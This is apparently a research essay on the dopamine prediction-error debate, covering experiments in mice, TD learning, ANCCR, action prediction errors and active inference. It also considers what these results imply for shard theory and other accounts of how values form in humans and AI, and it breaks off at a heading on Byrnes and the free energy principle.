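Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has led the defence of the prediction error account. In *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, published in The Transmitter, the laboratory replies that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of TD learning, which researchers already knew to be incomplete. It also disputes that looking back is special to ANCCR, since a TD learner uses each error to correct the value of the previous situation. Finally, it argues that the claim that TD learning is a poor way to learn is hard to reconcile with the fact that programs using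 it have beaten people at complex games. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it does not show that mice use it.

The stronger objections to ANCCR concern dopamine. In 2020 the Harvard group had mice move along a virtual corridor towards a reward and occasionally teleported them. Dopamine rose briefly when a mouse jumped towards the reward and fell briefly when it jumped away, as a prediction error signal should. Jeong and colleagues had written that ANCCR could explain these recordings, but when the Harvard group examined the output of their code, it did not match. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to reproduce the response to missing rewards. When juice fails to arrive, dopamine dips further after a cue that is followed by juice 90% of the time than after one that is followed by juice 10% of the time.

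Uchida's group also repeated the experiment with extra rewards in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). Some mice got the extra rewards without warning, and others got a separate cue before each one. Unannounced rewards weakened both the licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, as Jeong and colleagues had found, but announced rewards changed neither. On the simple backward count, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the responses equally, because either way the original cue comes before a smaller share of the rewards.

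TD learning can explain the drop if the learner also keeps a value for the time between trials. Suppose the cue is worth 1 and the time between trials is worth 0, so the cue produces an error of 1. If unannounced rewards raise the value of that time to 0.4, the same cue produces an error of only 0.6. Whether TD learning also explains why announced rewards make no difference depends on how the learner represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues hand-built a representation that worked, then found that neural networks trained by TD learning developed a similar one, which makes the hand-built version seem less ad hoc.

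With this result, one of the eleven tests no longer counts against TD learning and instead counts against ANCCR. The result doesn't address the other ten, and the reply in The Transmitter leaves open whether TD models can explain all of the data. The growing response to random drops of sugar looks especially hard for them to explain, since no later drop should be more surprising than the first.

### How much one reward teaches

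Namboodiri's laboratory has since found a pattern that TD learning did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught two groups of 19 mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other 600 seconds. If mice learn a fixed amount from each trial, both groups should need the same number of trials, and the 600-second group should take ten times as long.

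| Time between trials | Trials before mice licked at the tone | Trials before dopamine responded to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94 | 36 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Mice needed 94 trials to learn when trials were a minute apart and nine when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups learned in about an hour and a half. Mice given a tenth as many rewards over the same period therefore took no longer to learn. Other groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, needed about 176 and 17 trials. The same pattern held for fear, since mice that received shocks a third as often learned to freeze after a third as many shocks.

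The exact proportion was new, although spaced practice was already known to work better than cramming. Burke and colleagues explain it with a version of the backward-looking model in which each reward triggers learning and rarer rewards trigger more of it. A TD model could fit the numbers if its learning rate were set ten times higher for the mice with long gaps. But nothing in the algorithm makes the learning rate depend on the gap, so this would describe the result without explaining it.

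### A learning rate instead of an error

Dopamine might also control how much an animal learns without signaling whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) proposed this in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, after filming nine thirsty mice as they learned that a tone came before sweetened water. The researchers tracked licking, pupil size, and movements of the body, nose and whiskers.

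Mice with stronger dopamine responses to the first rewards ended up preparing less for the water (a correlation of −0.85) and were slower to collect it. If the dopamine response were the prediction error that drives learning, it would be more natural for them to prepare more and collect the water faster.

Coddington and colleagues built a model on REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method in Turner's argument about reward, which needs no value function. In simplified form:

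change in behaviour = dopamine × performance error

The performance error, which measures whether the mouse collected the water sooner or later than it expected, determines the direction of the learning step, while dopamine sets only its size.

This implies that if a mouse is already licking when the water arrives, extra dopamine should make it lick less in advance on later trials. Such a mouse is doing about as well as it can, so its performance error tends to be negative, say −0.2, and if a laser doubles the dopamine signal, the change becomes −0.4. A mouse that was not licking can mostly only improve, so extra dopamine should make it lick more. If dopamine were instead a reward or a positive error, a burst straight after licking should encourage licking.

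The researchers stimulated five mice only on trials with advance licking and six others only on trials without it. The first group ended up licking less than the second, as the model predicted. Simulations in which dopamine acted as an error or as a simple reward got at least one group wrong.

The effect depended heavily on the strength of the stimulation. These pulses lasted 150 milliseconds and roughly doubled the natural response to the water. When the researchers gave other mice stronger pulses of 500 milliseconds on trials with licking, the effect reversed and licking increased. In a separate experiment, a flash of light came before stimulation about 150 times a day for five days. Dopamine began responding to the flash only in the mice that received the stronger pulses, which produced more than five times the natural response.

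The causal experiment on blocking that supports the standard account used one-second stimulation, so some of its results may apply to unusually large bursts but not to those triggered by juice or sugar water. However, the groups in the new experiments were small, and Coddington and colleagues could explain the effects of strong pulses only by adding an assumption to their model that these pulses also increase the performance error.

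### Errors about actions

There is good evidence for a dopamine signal outside the nucleus accumbens that is unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward.

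Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned away from the side of the brain being recorded, and it hardly responded to the reward. The signal behaved like an *action prediction error*, which is the action taken minus how strongly the animal expected to take it. If a mouse turns left at a high sound half the time, a left turn produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1. The response shrank as the mice learned and grew again when researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not change the response.

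When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became more likely to make the same choice when it heard the same sound. The stimulation did not make mice prefer the place where they received it. Mice without the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and never performed as well as other mice.

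Greenstreet and colleagues describe action prediction error as complementing reward prediction error rather than replacing it. They found ordinary reward signals in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. In their model, a learner with only action prediction errors keeps choosing at random because it repeats its past choices. Paired with a reward learner, it turns choices that reward has favoured into habits and gradually takes over control of them. The tail of the striatum seems to do the same in mice. Switching off its neurons had little effect early in training, but began to disrupt the mice's choices once they were right about 65 per cent of the time.

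The researchers excluded eight mice because dopamine at their recording sites responded to reward, which they took as a sign that the fibres had missed the tail. They checked the anatomy in six of the eight, but excluding mice partly because they showed reward responses makes the absence of those responses in the remaining mice less informative.

### Learning or movement

All these accounts treat dopamine as a teaching signal of some kind. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) propose instead that dopamine adjusts the strength of an animal's actions as they happen. They used force sensors to detect small movements in mice that looked passive because their heads were held still during a task with a cue and a reward. As mice learn, they begin to move at the cue instead of waiting for the reward,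 so changes in dopamine that look like a shifting prediction error could come from changes in movement. They found that movement explained the dopamine signals for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

Recording studies have trouble separating learning from movement because the two change together. Experiments that stimulate dopamine can better separate them, and most of those described here count against a pure movement account. Coddington and colleagues boosted the dopamine response to the cue on random trials, and the mice licked 2.3 times a second with or without the boost. Greenstreet and colleagues found that stimulation in the tail of the striatum did not change how mice moved around an open box. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller* describes experiments in which changing quick bursts of dopamine had no effect on how vigorously animals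 moved, while raising its baseline level restored normal movement. The rats in the earlier blocking paper behaved differently a day after their last stimulation, which an effect on movement during stimulation can't explain.

The dopamine prediction error may well both change what an animal learns and directly affect how strongly it responds to a cue. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) concluded that it does both after combining existing data with models in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. Uchida and Samuel Gershman, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the study with extra rewards, so this concession comes from defenders of TD learning.

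### Dopamine ramps

In some experiments, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already knows about, for instance while it runs down a familiar track. TD learning does not easily explain these *dopamine ramps*. A large error near the end of the track should raise the value of the places just before it, which should make the error smaller on the next run. After enough runs, the ramp should disappear.

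A model proposed in 2026 offers a way out. It assumes that the brain estimates value in two ways, by slow TD learning and by a quick calculation from a mental map of how far away the reward is. The map helps to set the target that the learner moves towards, but only the slowly learned value counts as the old prediction:

error = r + γ × (average of mapped and learned value of the next place) − learned value of this place

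Suppose a mouse has just discovered the reward, so its learned values are still 0. On its map, the last three places on the track have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, and leaving aside the reward itself, the prediction errors on entering these places ramp up from about 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.45. As the learned values approach those on the map, the ramp flattens. Ramps in mice do fade over long training, and they return when the experimenters move the larger reward to the other end of the track.

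The model also reproduces the teleport results, but so far it mainly explains findings that were already known. Its most useful prediction is that ramps will vanish if researchers silence the path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons, which in the model carries the mapped values.

### Can anything refute TD learning?

Namboodiri sees ramps as an example of a larger problem. In his essay for The Transmitter, he argues that TD learning has become a family of models. Different models use different mechanisms to explain ramps and simple conditioning, and he knows of no single version that covers everything. Modellers have the most freedom in choosing the *state space*, the list of situations to which the learner assigns values. Nobody can observe this list in a mouse's head, so a modeller can keep changing it until the model fits. If successes count for the whole family but failures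 count only against individual models, no experiment can refute the family. Some colleagues have told him that the theory isn't falsifiable and is best treated as a tool for thinking.

Jeong and colleagues had conceded the same point about their own results, which could rule out TD learning with conventional assumptions about states, but not every possible version of it.

*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* makes a related criticism of all models descended from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. They predict the strength of an association, which nobody can observe, without specifying how that strength produces behaviour.

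In its reply, Uchida's laboratory compares TD learning to the ideal gas law, which is extremely useful even though no real gas obeys it exactly. This defends TD learning as a tool but more or less concedes Namboodiri's point. The reply also makes a better argument, that a fair test should target something every version of TD learning shares. In every version, the error depends on the change in value from one moment to the next, however the states are defined. The teleport experiment tested this and could have contradicted it. If dopamine had jumped to a new level after a teleport and stayed there, it would have looked like value rather than an error, and choosing different states would not easily have reconciled that result with TD learning.

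The criticism therefore applies to many of the individual disputes but not to the theory's core. Explaining the extra rewards with a new representation of waiting time supports TD learning less than a prediction made in advance would have. ANCCR also has some freedom, because it must assume how far back an animal looks. Jeong and colleagues simply set this from the time between rewards.

### A circuit that subtracts

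Some of the newest evidence for TD learning comes from the wiring of dopamine circuits. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes work that Uchida's team posted as a preprint in October 2025. The team let mice smell an odour and then, instead of giving them water or food, stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Neurons there called D1 medium spiny neurons came to respond to the odour as they do when it predicts a real reward. When the team stimulated these neurons directly, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet.

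That sequence is enough to compute a difference. Suppose an odour raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, so that the neurons' activity over five moments is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The dopamine neurons receive this as excitation and, one moment later, as inhibition:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed inhibition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

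The result is a single burst when the odour arrives, equal to the new prediction minus the old one. The circuit worked this way even in untrained mice, so the ability to calculate the error seems inborn.

Nathaniel Daw of Princeton, who was not involved in the study, called it "really beautiful" and thinks it strengthens the prediction error account. Kauê Costa, who led the work on neutral sounds, was struck that reward learning might not need higher brain areas for this calculation. He also pointed out that the team measured the mice's facial expressions, not their choices, and that the rest of the brain was awake and could have contributed.

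Namboodiri accepts that the study shows where the brain computes a temporal difference, but says it does not completely rule out ANCCR, which also compares the current state with the previous one. So he and Uchida agree on more than they did in 2022. Both think dopamine neurons calculate a difference over time and that this signal guides learning. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

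Uchida and Namboodiri still disagree about what the difference measures. Uchida thinks it is a change in expected reward, while Namboodiri thinks it is part of working out what caused the reward. An independent study, discussed by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) in *Dopamine and learning*, supports Uchida. It found that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by making the reward seem better. The main doubt about the earlier blocking experiment was that the laser might only have made the reward seem better. In Namboodiri's favour, nobody has yet derived the proportional effect of the time between rewards from TD learning.

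Daw lists two questions that neither theory answers. Researchers do not know where all the error signals go or how different parts of the brain use them. They also do not know how the brain determines what a reward is worth in the first place.

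## What the dopamine dispute means for theories of value formation

Researchers in the dopamine dispute write mostly about experiments with rodents and sugar water and don't address shard theory or AGI, so we largely have to infer what their results mean for theories of value formation. Those inferences are weaker than the experiments they are based on. The dispute also matters more for alignment claims that require the brain to learn by a particular rule than for those that require only that rewards strengthen behaviour somehow.

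### Reward need not become the goal

Turner's claim that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal depends on very little neuroscience. Some signal has to strengthen whatever led to a good result, whether or not the agent wants that signal. Every account in the dispute allows this. A dopamine burst might raise the value of the tone that came before the sugar, prompt the mouse to look back for the sugar's cause, or set how much the mouse learns from its last attempt. In all three cases, the mouse can learn about sugar without any notion of dopamine.

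A control experiment by Burke and colleagues fits Turner's claim rather well. They gave mice sugar water about every ten minutes, always after a tone, and added two helpings of chocolate milk in each gap. The mice should have needed about 27 trials to learn what the tone meant if they treated all rewards alike, and 8.5 if they kept the two drinks completely separate. They needed 12, so they seem to have learned mostly about sugar and only slightly about sweet drinks in general. Burke and colleagues were testing what controls the speed of learning, so the idea that a learner may come to want juice and not reward as such is an inference from their result.

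The same method might help fill a gap in shard theory. Pope and Turner do not say how similar two rewards must be to build the same shard. An experimenter could measure how much one reward slows learning about another and use that as a rough scale of similarity.

### Does the most rewarded value grow strongest?

Shard theory's explanation of why people care more about a child in front of them than about a distant one assumes that more reinforcement makes a learned value stronger. Turner's expectation that his robot's diamond shard will grow strongest rests on the same assumption. Whether they are right depends on how much the person or robot learns from each reward.

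Take a toddler whose father smiles at her once a minute and who gets a sip of juice every ten minutes. In an hour she gets 60 smiles and 6 sips. Suppose that she finds them equally rewarding, and that each reward closes a fixed share, a, of the distance between the present strength of the learned value and a maximum of 1. After n rewards the strength is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Under the proportional rule that Burke and colleagues found in mice, *a* is ten times larger for the sips because they come ten times further apart.

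| | Share closed by each smile | Share closed by each sip | Strength from 60 smiles | Strength from 6 sips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Step proportional to the gap | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

With a fixed step, the smiles teach about ten times as much as the sips. With a proportional step, 60 rewards × 1 minute equals 6 rewards × 10 minutes, and the totals match. (The fixed-step advantage lasts only while learning is far from complete. If each reward closed a tenth of the distance, the strengths after an hour would be 0.998 and 0.47.)

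A brain might learn this way because ANCCR's backward-looking count and its overall rates of tones and sugar have to cover the same stretch of the past, or the calculation goes wrong. To cover the last hour, a learner should give each reward a weight of about 1/60 if there were 60 rewards in that hour, and about 1/6 if there were 6.

If human values grew by the proportional rule, shard theory's predictions would depend on the length of time over which rewards came, not on their number. The father's smiles would have no initial advantage over the juice, and the rarity of rewards for helping distant children would not by itself explain why people care less about those children. Nobody has tested this in people, and three details of the mouse experiments limit how widely the rule could apply.

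- The gaps themselves have to be long. Mice that got only six rewards a day, but a minute apart, learned as slowly per reward as mice that got fifty.
- The rule held for gaps of 30 seconds to ten minutes. With an hour between trials, mice should have learned in 1.3 trials and took 3.6. That is more than three hours of training where the other groups needed about an hour and a half, so very rare rewards did teach less per hour. Most of the rewards in a childhood come further apart than the range in which the rule worked.
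- Faster learning did not mean stronger behaviour in the end. Mice with one-minute and ten-minute gaps finished up licking about equally, at roughly four licks a second.

Strength is hard to define even in a mouse. The trained dopamine response to the tone was 31 per cent of the largest response to sugar with one-minute gaps, 47 per cent with ten-minute gaps and 98 per cent with hour-long gaps, although licking did not differ in the same way. When sugar followed the tone only half the time, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn but ended up licking less than half as fast. Two of those ten mice never learned to lick in advance, yet their dopamine neurons began responding to the tone. Shard theorists would need to specify which of these measures corresponds to a strong shard.

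None of this applies directly to Turner's robot. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the developers choose the learning rate, and the time since the last reward does not affect it. The diamond shard could therefore grow with the number of rewards even if a child's values do not. In that case Turner's prediction about the robot might be right, but human childhood would be poor evidence for it.

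### A value function that guides plans

Byrnes needs more than a rule for how fast learning goes, because in his model dopamine trains a value function that determines which plans a person pursues. In The Transmitter, Uchida's laboratory describes expected reward as an essential variable that a TD learner computes continuously. An ANCCR learner instead mainly computes how likely one event is to lead to another, and it does so when an event it already treats as significant occurs.

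An ANCCR learner could still judge a plan by multiplying the chance of an outcome by what the outcome is worth at that moment. If a tone leads to sugar 90 per cent of the time and sugar is worth 1, the result is 0.9, the same value a TD learner would have stored. The two learners' values can differ when circumstances change. Byrnes explains his habit of reaching for his phone by saying that the reaching acquired value of its own. If the brain calculated values only when needed, a means would lose its appeal as soon as it stopped leading to anything valuable, and people would confuse means with ends much less than Byrnes supposes. This is an inference about a simplified ANCCR learner, and the phone habit is, if anything, a reason to doubt that people learn that way.

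The evidence on whether dopamine trains a value function is mixed. The extra-reward experiment by Qian and colleagues favours TD learning, and so does the dopamine circuit that subtracts an old prediction from a new one. Mesa adds that the balance of excitation and inhibition in this circuit may set how long an animal will wait for a reward. For instance, if the excitation were 0.9 times as strong as the delayed inhibition, the circuit would compute 0.9 × V(next) − V(now), which applies a discount factor of 0.9.

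Byrnes also does not rely on every part of the textbook account that its critics attack. Jeong and colleagues did not find an error signal moving back from reward to cue, but this does not trouble him because he already thought such shifts were rare in animals.

Another result fits his account less well. If a tone has gained value, leaving out the sugar should immediately produce a negative prediction error. Burke and colleagues gave mice sugar after half of the tones. Dopamine began responding to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but it did not dip when the sugar was missing until about 107. They concede that a TD model could fit these results if the mice learned that the tone predicted sugar before they learned when the sugar would arrive. If people learn in the same order, a new desire would form well before disappointment began to correct it.

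### Habits without reward

According to shard theory, every shard comes from past reinforcement. The action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in the tail of the striatum could produce a tendency without reinforcement. Suppose a mouse hears a certain sound and expects to turn left with probability 0.5, and each left turn moves that expectation a tenth of the way to 1. After ten left turns in a row the expectation is 0.83, whether or not any of them brought water. Similarly, a child whose parents make her say grace before every meal might acquire a lasting habit without ever being rewarded for it.

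Something still has to cause the first repetitions, and in the mice it was reward. It is also doubtful that such a habit is a learned value, because it only links one movement to one sound. The finding is a weaker objection to shard theory than to the practice of inferring values from behaviour. Someone who always says grace may do so because they care about it or only because they have repeated it so often.

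Repetition may matter more for skills and habits than for learning what predicts a reward. Burke and colleagues found that packing extra rewards into the same hour did not help mice learn. The researchers suspect practice helps with skills because skills require fine distinctions, such as hearing the difference between two nearly identical notes.

The formula for action prediction errors also appears in AI training. In Turner's REINFORCE formula, taking an action that had probability p raises its logit in proportion to reward × (1 − p). If the reward is 1 for every action, this leaves 1 − p, which is the action prediction error. Pre-training likewise raises the logit of the token that came next in proportion to 1 minus its predicted probability. The matching formulas suggest that reward learning is the wrong brain process to compare with pre-training, although they don't show that a mouse's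 habits and a language model's text are the same kind of thing.

### One signal for facts and values

In Pope and Turner's account, prediction builds a person's world model and reward builds their values. Byrnes makes much the same division. This division does not fit neatly with experiments in which dopamine bursts taught rats that one neutral event follows another, without making either event valuable. It would fit neatly if the dopamine signal carried only reward errors.

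*Association learning* (Kendig and Bradfield, 2022) discusses a related case in which a neutral stimulus follows the reward. A TD learner would give the stimulus no value, because no reward comes after it. In experiments by Seitz et al. (2022), rats learned the connection anyway, and dopamine bursts were critical to that learning. Seitz et al. complain that earlier research on the dopamine prediction error dealt almost exclusively with cues that come before rewards.

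Defenders of the standard account can explain some of this. Schultz (2016) divides the dopamine response into an early part, which reacts to anything that might turn out to be a reward, and a later main part, which carries the prediction error. Neutral sounds would set off only the early part. That explains why the neurons fire at a neutral sound, but not why artificial bursts help a rat learn which sound comes next.

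Byrnes has a practical reason for separating the two kinds of learning. Correcting a prediction of everything a person is about to see would require at least one dopamine neuron for each detail that could be wrong. He has suggested that some decision-making areas might learn sequences of events by themselves, but only when dopamine is present. These areas would then learn from the events themselves, with dopamine controlling when they learn.

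If that is right, facts and values are still different, but rewards influence both, and we would expect people to know most about whatever has rewarded or surprised them. A burst of dopamine would also not be enough to show that someone is forming a learned value, because they may only be learning what happens next.

### Is Byrnes's dopamine model testable?

In the 1990s view, one dopamine signal carries one TD error. Byrnes considers this view badly outdated and has said that nobody serious believes it any more. Uchida's laboratory still defends a later version of it, but Byrnes is right that dopamine neurons do many different things. The Simons Foundation's *Dopamine* (2019) describes some that respond to reward and others that respond to an animal's position, speed or acceleration.

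In his model, the brain has hundreds of thought assessors, and each needs its own correction. He therefore expects the activity of dopamine neurons in a rat in a maze to rise and fall for all sorts of reasons. He once wrote that almost any experiment linking a dopamine neuron to some aspect of behaviour would probably fit his model.

A reader on the forum where he published this thought it was a bad sign. A good model should rule out some otherwise plausible patterns of firing, or predict some that nobody else would expect. The recordings so far do not test a model that can accommodate all of them.

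Byrnes replied that he had been arguing against the 1990s theory, which does seem to imply a single signal with one clear function. He agreed that theories with dozens of signals are easy to invent and that the literature is full of them. He also said he has many more opinions about dopamine than he has published, because explaining them might help people build AGI without making it safer.

The reply concedes most of the objection. Variety among dopamine neurons counts against the old theory, but it doesn't favour Byrnes's model over the many others that also predict it. By 2023 Byrnes had come to think that his explanation covered only dopamine neurons at the edges of the midbrain regions, and that something closer to distributional learning explains the variety researchers more often measure. He may have a good reason for keeping some opinions private, but nobody can test a prediction he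 hasn't published.

The anatomy offers critics more support. Byrnes expects the amygdala and neighbouring areas to contain dozens of small, genetically specified groups of cells, each with its own training signal and its own target in the hypothalamus or brainstem. He points out that researchers have linked dopamine neurons that fire at unpleasant events to five regions, and that he places such groups in four of them.

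This version of the model would be wrong about the assessors for freezing and for stress hormones if recordings showed that the dopamine fibres reaching all these groups carried the same reward prediction error, because those assessors would then not receive separate teaching signals. Byrnes might respond by assigning the assessors to other brain regions, since he wrote in a note on *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that his changes of mind since 2021 had mostly concerned how the brain's anatomy carries out his scheme. For a fair test, he would need to name the regions before anyone makes the recordings.

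## Active inference as a rival account of preference

Nearly all theories of reward learning assume that some events are rewarding and that the brain treats those events specially. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, has no separate reward signal. Its agents expect certain things to happen and act to make them happen, so an animal that looks for food is fulfilling its own prediction that it will be fed. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) argued that such agents could produce complicated adaptive behaviour without any notion of reward or value.

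### Surprise and free energy

The theory begins with the fact that a living thing can survive in only a small range of states. A fish on dry land, for example, is in a very improbable state for a fish. *Surprise* measures this improbability as the negative natural logarithm of an observation's probability. An observation with a probability of 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61. The term doesn't imply that the animal feels surprised. An animal that keeps its average surprise low stays in the states in which it can survive.

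An animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can calculate *variational free energy*, which is never smaller than surprise:

free energy = −ln p(o) + D[q(s), p(s | o)]

Here o is the observation and s is its hidden cause. q(s) is the animal's belief about the cause, and p(s | o) is what it would believe if it reasoned perfectly. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. If the surprise is 1.61 and the divergence is 0.3, the free energy is 1.91. Better perception can remove the 0.3, but to get below 1.61 the animal has to act so that it senses something less surprising. The *free energy principle* holds that perception and action both work to reduce free energy.

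Friston and colleagues report that when people first hear that animals act to avoid surprise, they always object that the best way to do so would be to sit in a dark room. They reply that anyone who stays there will eventually become dehydrated, which is surprising. This reply works only if thirst stays surprising however long it lasts, so some of the animal's expectations have to resist being changed by experience.

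### The car that expected to reach the top

Friston and colleagues tried their theory on a standard problem from reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would typically learn a value for each combination of position and speed.

Friston and colleagues instead built an artificial environment in which extra forces carried the car to the top. For 16 trials, a simulated agent learned to predict the car's motion while the engine was off and random pushes moved the car. The researchers then removed the extra forces, stopped the learning and switched the engine on. The agent still expected the car to end up at the top. Whenever the car's motion differed from the prediction, the engine corrected it, so the car backed away from its goal, gained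 speed and climbed the hill. A simulated wind hardly affected the car.

The agent never received a reward, but the researchers had first decided where the car should end up and designed the extra forces accordingly. They concede that they could be accused of having done all the hard work, but reply that the agent had no policy to find and only had to learn what to expect. This does differ from trial and error, but it makes the experiment look more like teaching by demonstration than like an animal discovering how to get food.

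### Dopamine as confidence

The agent could have removed its prediction errors by changing its expectations, but it drove uphill instead because the researchers had made it confident in those expectations. Active inference calls this confidence *precision*, and Friston and colleagues suggested that dopamine might encode it. When they gradually lowered the precision, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it no longer moved against gravity. They compare this to the lack of movement in Parkinson's disease, which is harder to explain directly if dopamine is purely a teaching signal.

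Later versions of the theory link dopamine to confidence in plans. On this reading, a light that reliably comes before juice makes a monkey more confident that its current plan will bring juice, and it becomes less confident if the juice fails to arrive. The theory can therefore account for the burst of dopamine activity when the light appears and the dip when the juice is omitted, which are the classic evidence for reward prediction errors.

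As an animal grows familiar with something, its confidence in its predictions should rise and its prediction errors should shrink. Friston and colleagues proposed that a stimulus which triggers dopamine may be signalling that predictions are precise, and they cited as support that dopamine also responds to striking events that aren't rewards. But when rats heard neutral sounds in fixed pairs, the dopamine response to the second sound shrank as it became predictable, although confidence should have grown. A defender could say that dopamine tracks changes in confidence, which get smaller with practice, but that would bring the theory much closer to the error-signal account it was supposed to replace.

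### Risk and ambiguity

The 2009 car only corrected the errors of the moment. To choose between plans, later agents use *expected free energy*, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write as the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* is the divergence between the outcomes that the agent predicts under a plan and the outcomes that it prefers. The agent's preferences are themselves a probability distribution, a kind of prior belief about what will happen to it. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. The agent picks the plan with the lowest total. (Papers on active inference call such a plan a "policy", although it is a sequence of actions and not a mapping from situations to actions.)

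Suppose an agent can always see whether it has food, so there is no ambiguity, and it prefers food with probability 0.8 and no food with probability 0.2. For a plan that brings food 90 per cent of the time,

risk = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

Risk also equals the average surprise of the outcomes, measured against the agent's preferences, minus the uncertainty about which outcome will occur:

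| Chance of food under the plan | Average surprise | Uncertainty about the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 90% | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |

A reward maximizer would choose the plan that guarantees food. The active inference agent ranks that plan no higher than one with a 50% chance of food. It ranks highest the plan that leaves it hungry one time in five, because those odds match its preferences exactly.

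The ambiguity term makes the agent seek informative situations. Suppose two plans have equal risk, but one ends in a lit kitchen and the other in a dark one, where the cupboard looks full half the time whether or not it is. The dark kitchen adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the second plan's score, so the agent chooses the lit one. Reinforcement learners often need an extra bonus to explore, and supporters of active inference see it as an advantage that their formula already includes curiosity.

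### When it agrees with reward maximization

Da Costa and colleagues turn rewards into preferences by making each state's preferred probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how strongly the agent is drawn to rewarding states. If food is worth 1 and no food is worth 0, a β of 1.39 gives the preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. Raising β moves the preferred probability of food towards 1. Once that probability passes about 0.96, the agent chooses the plan that guarantees food over the one that brings it 90 per cent of the time. In the limit of infinite β, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one that leaves the most options open.

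Even then, the standard method of active inference is guaranteed to pick the best action only when it looks one step ahead. Over longer plans it can fail, because it scores whole sequences of actions fixed in advance. Suppose a hungry agent can go either to a shop that has food 70 per cent of the time or to a market where one of two food stalls, chosen at random, is open each day. Going to the market and then to a stall chosen in advance succeeds only half the time, so the standard agent goes to the shop. But an agent that waited until it reached the market to choose could see which stall was open and would always eat. A newer method, *sophisticated inference*, works backwards from the last decision and takes into account what the agent will do once it sees more. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method maximises reward over any finite number of steps, provided that the agent knows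 how its actions change the world and infers its situation correctly.

The equivalence makes it hard to distinguish the two theories by watching behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open instead of purely maximising reward. They also point out that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, and that many modern reinforcement learning algorithms encourage it. One of these, soft actor-critic, maximises reward and randomness together. A better test would offer people a choice like the one in the table, but the experimenter would need to know their preferences beforehand, because preferences inferred from the same choices could be adjusted to fit either theory.

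### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) showed that expected free energy is not quite ordinary free energy extended into the future, although supporters often present it that way. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for beliefs that move far from where they started, which keeps an agent from reading too much into one observation. When free energy is extended into the future in the most natural way, the penalty applies to everything the agent expects to learn, so the agent avoids information. Expected free energy is this extended free energy minus the expected gain in information. The agent's curiosity therefore depends on a choice about how to extend free energy, and does not follow from the free energy principle alone.

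Millidge and colleagues proposed another objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, which also encourages exploration. Others have tried to justify expected free energy itself. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives it from a description of the most likely paths of certain physical systems, which behave as if they were seeking information and avoiding cost. However, *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) finds that only one setting yields all four common versions of the formula, and that this setting has no known justification and restricts what an agent can prefer to observe.

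Suppose a full cupboard looks full 90 per cent of the time and an empty one looks full 20 per cent of the time. Whatever mixture of full and empty cupboards the agent prefers, the matching preference for seeing a full-looking cupboard lies between 0.2 and 0.9. This rules out a near-certain preference such as 0.99, which is the kind that makes active inference agree with reward maximization.

This removes one reason for believing active inference, which was that its account of curiosity seemed to follow from the conditions for staying alive. The theory may still describe animals well.

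### Byrnes against the free energy principle

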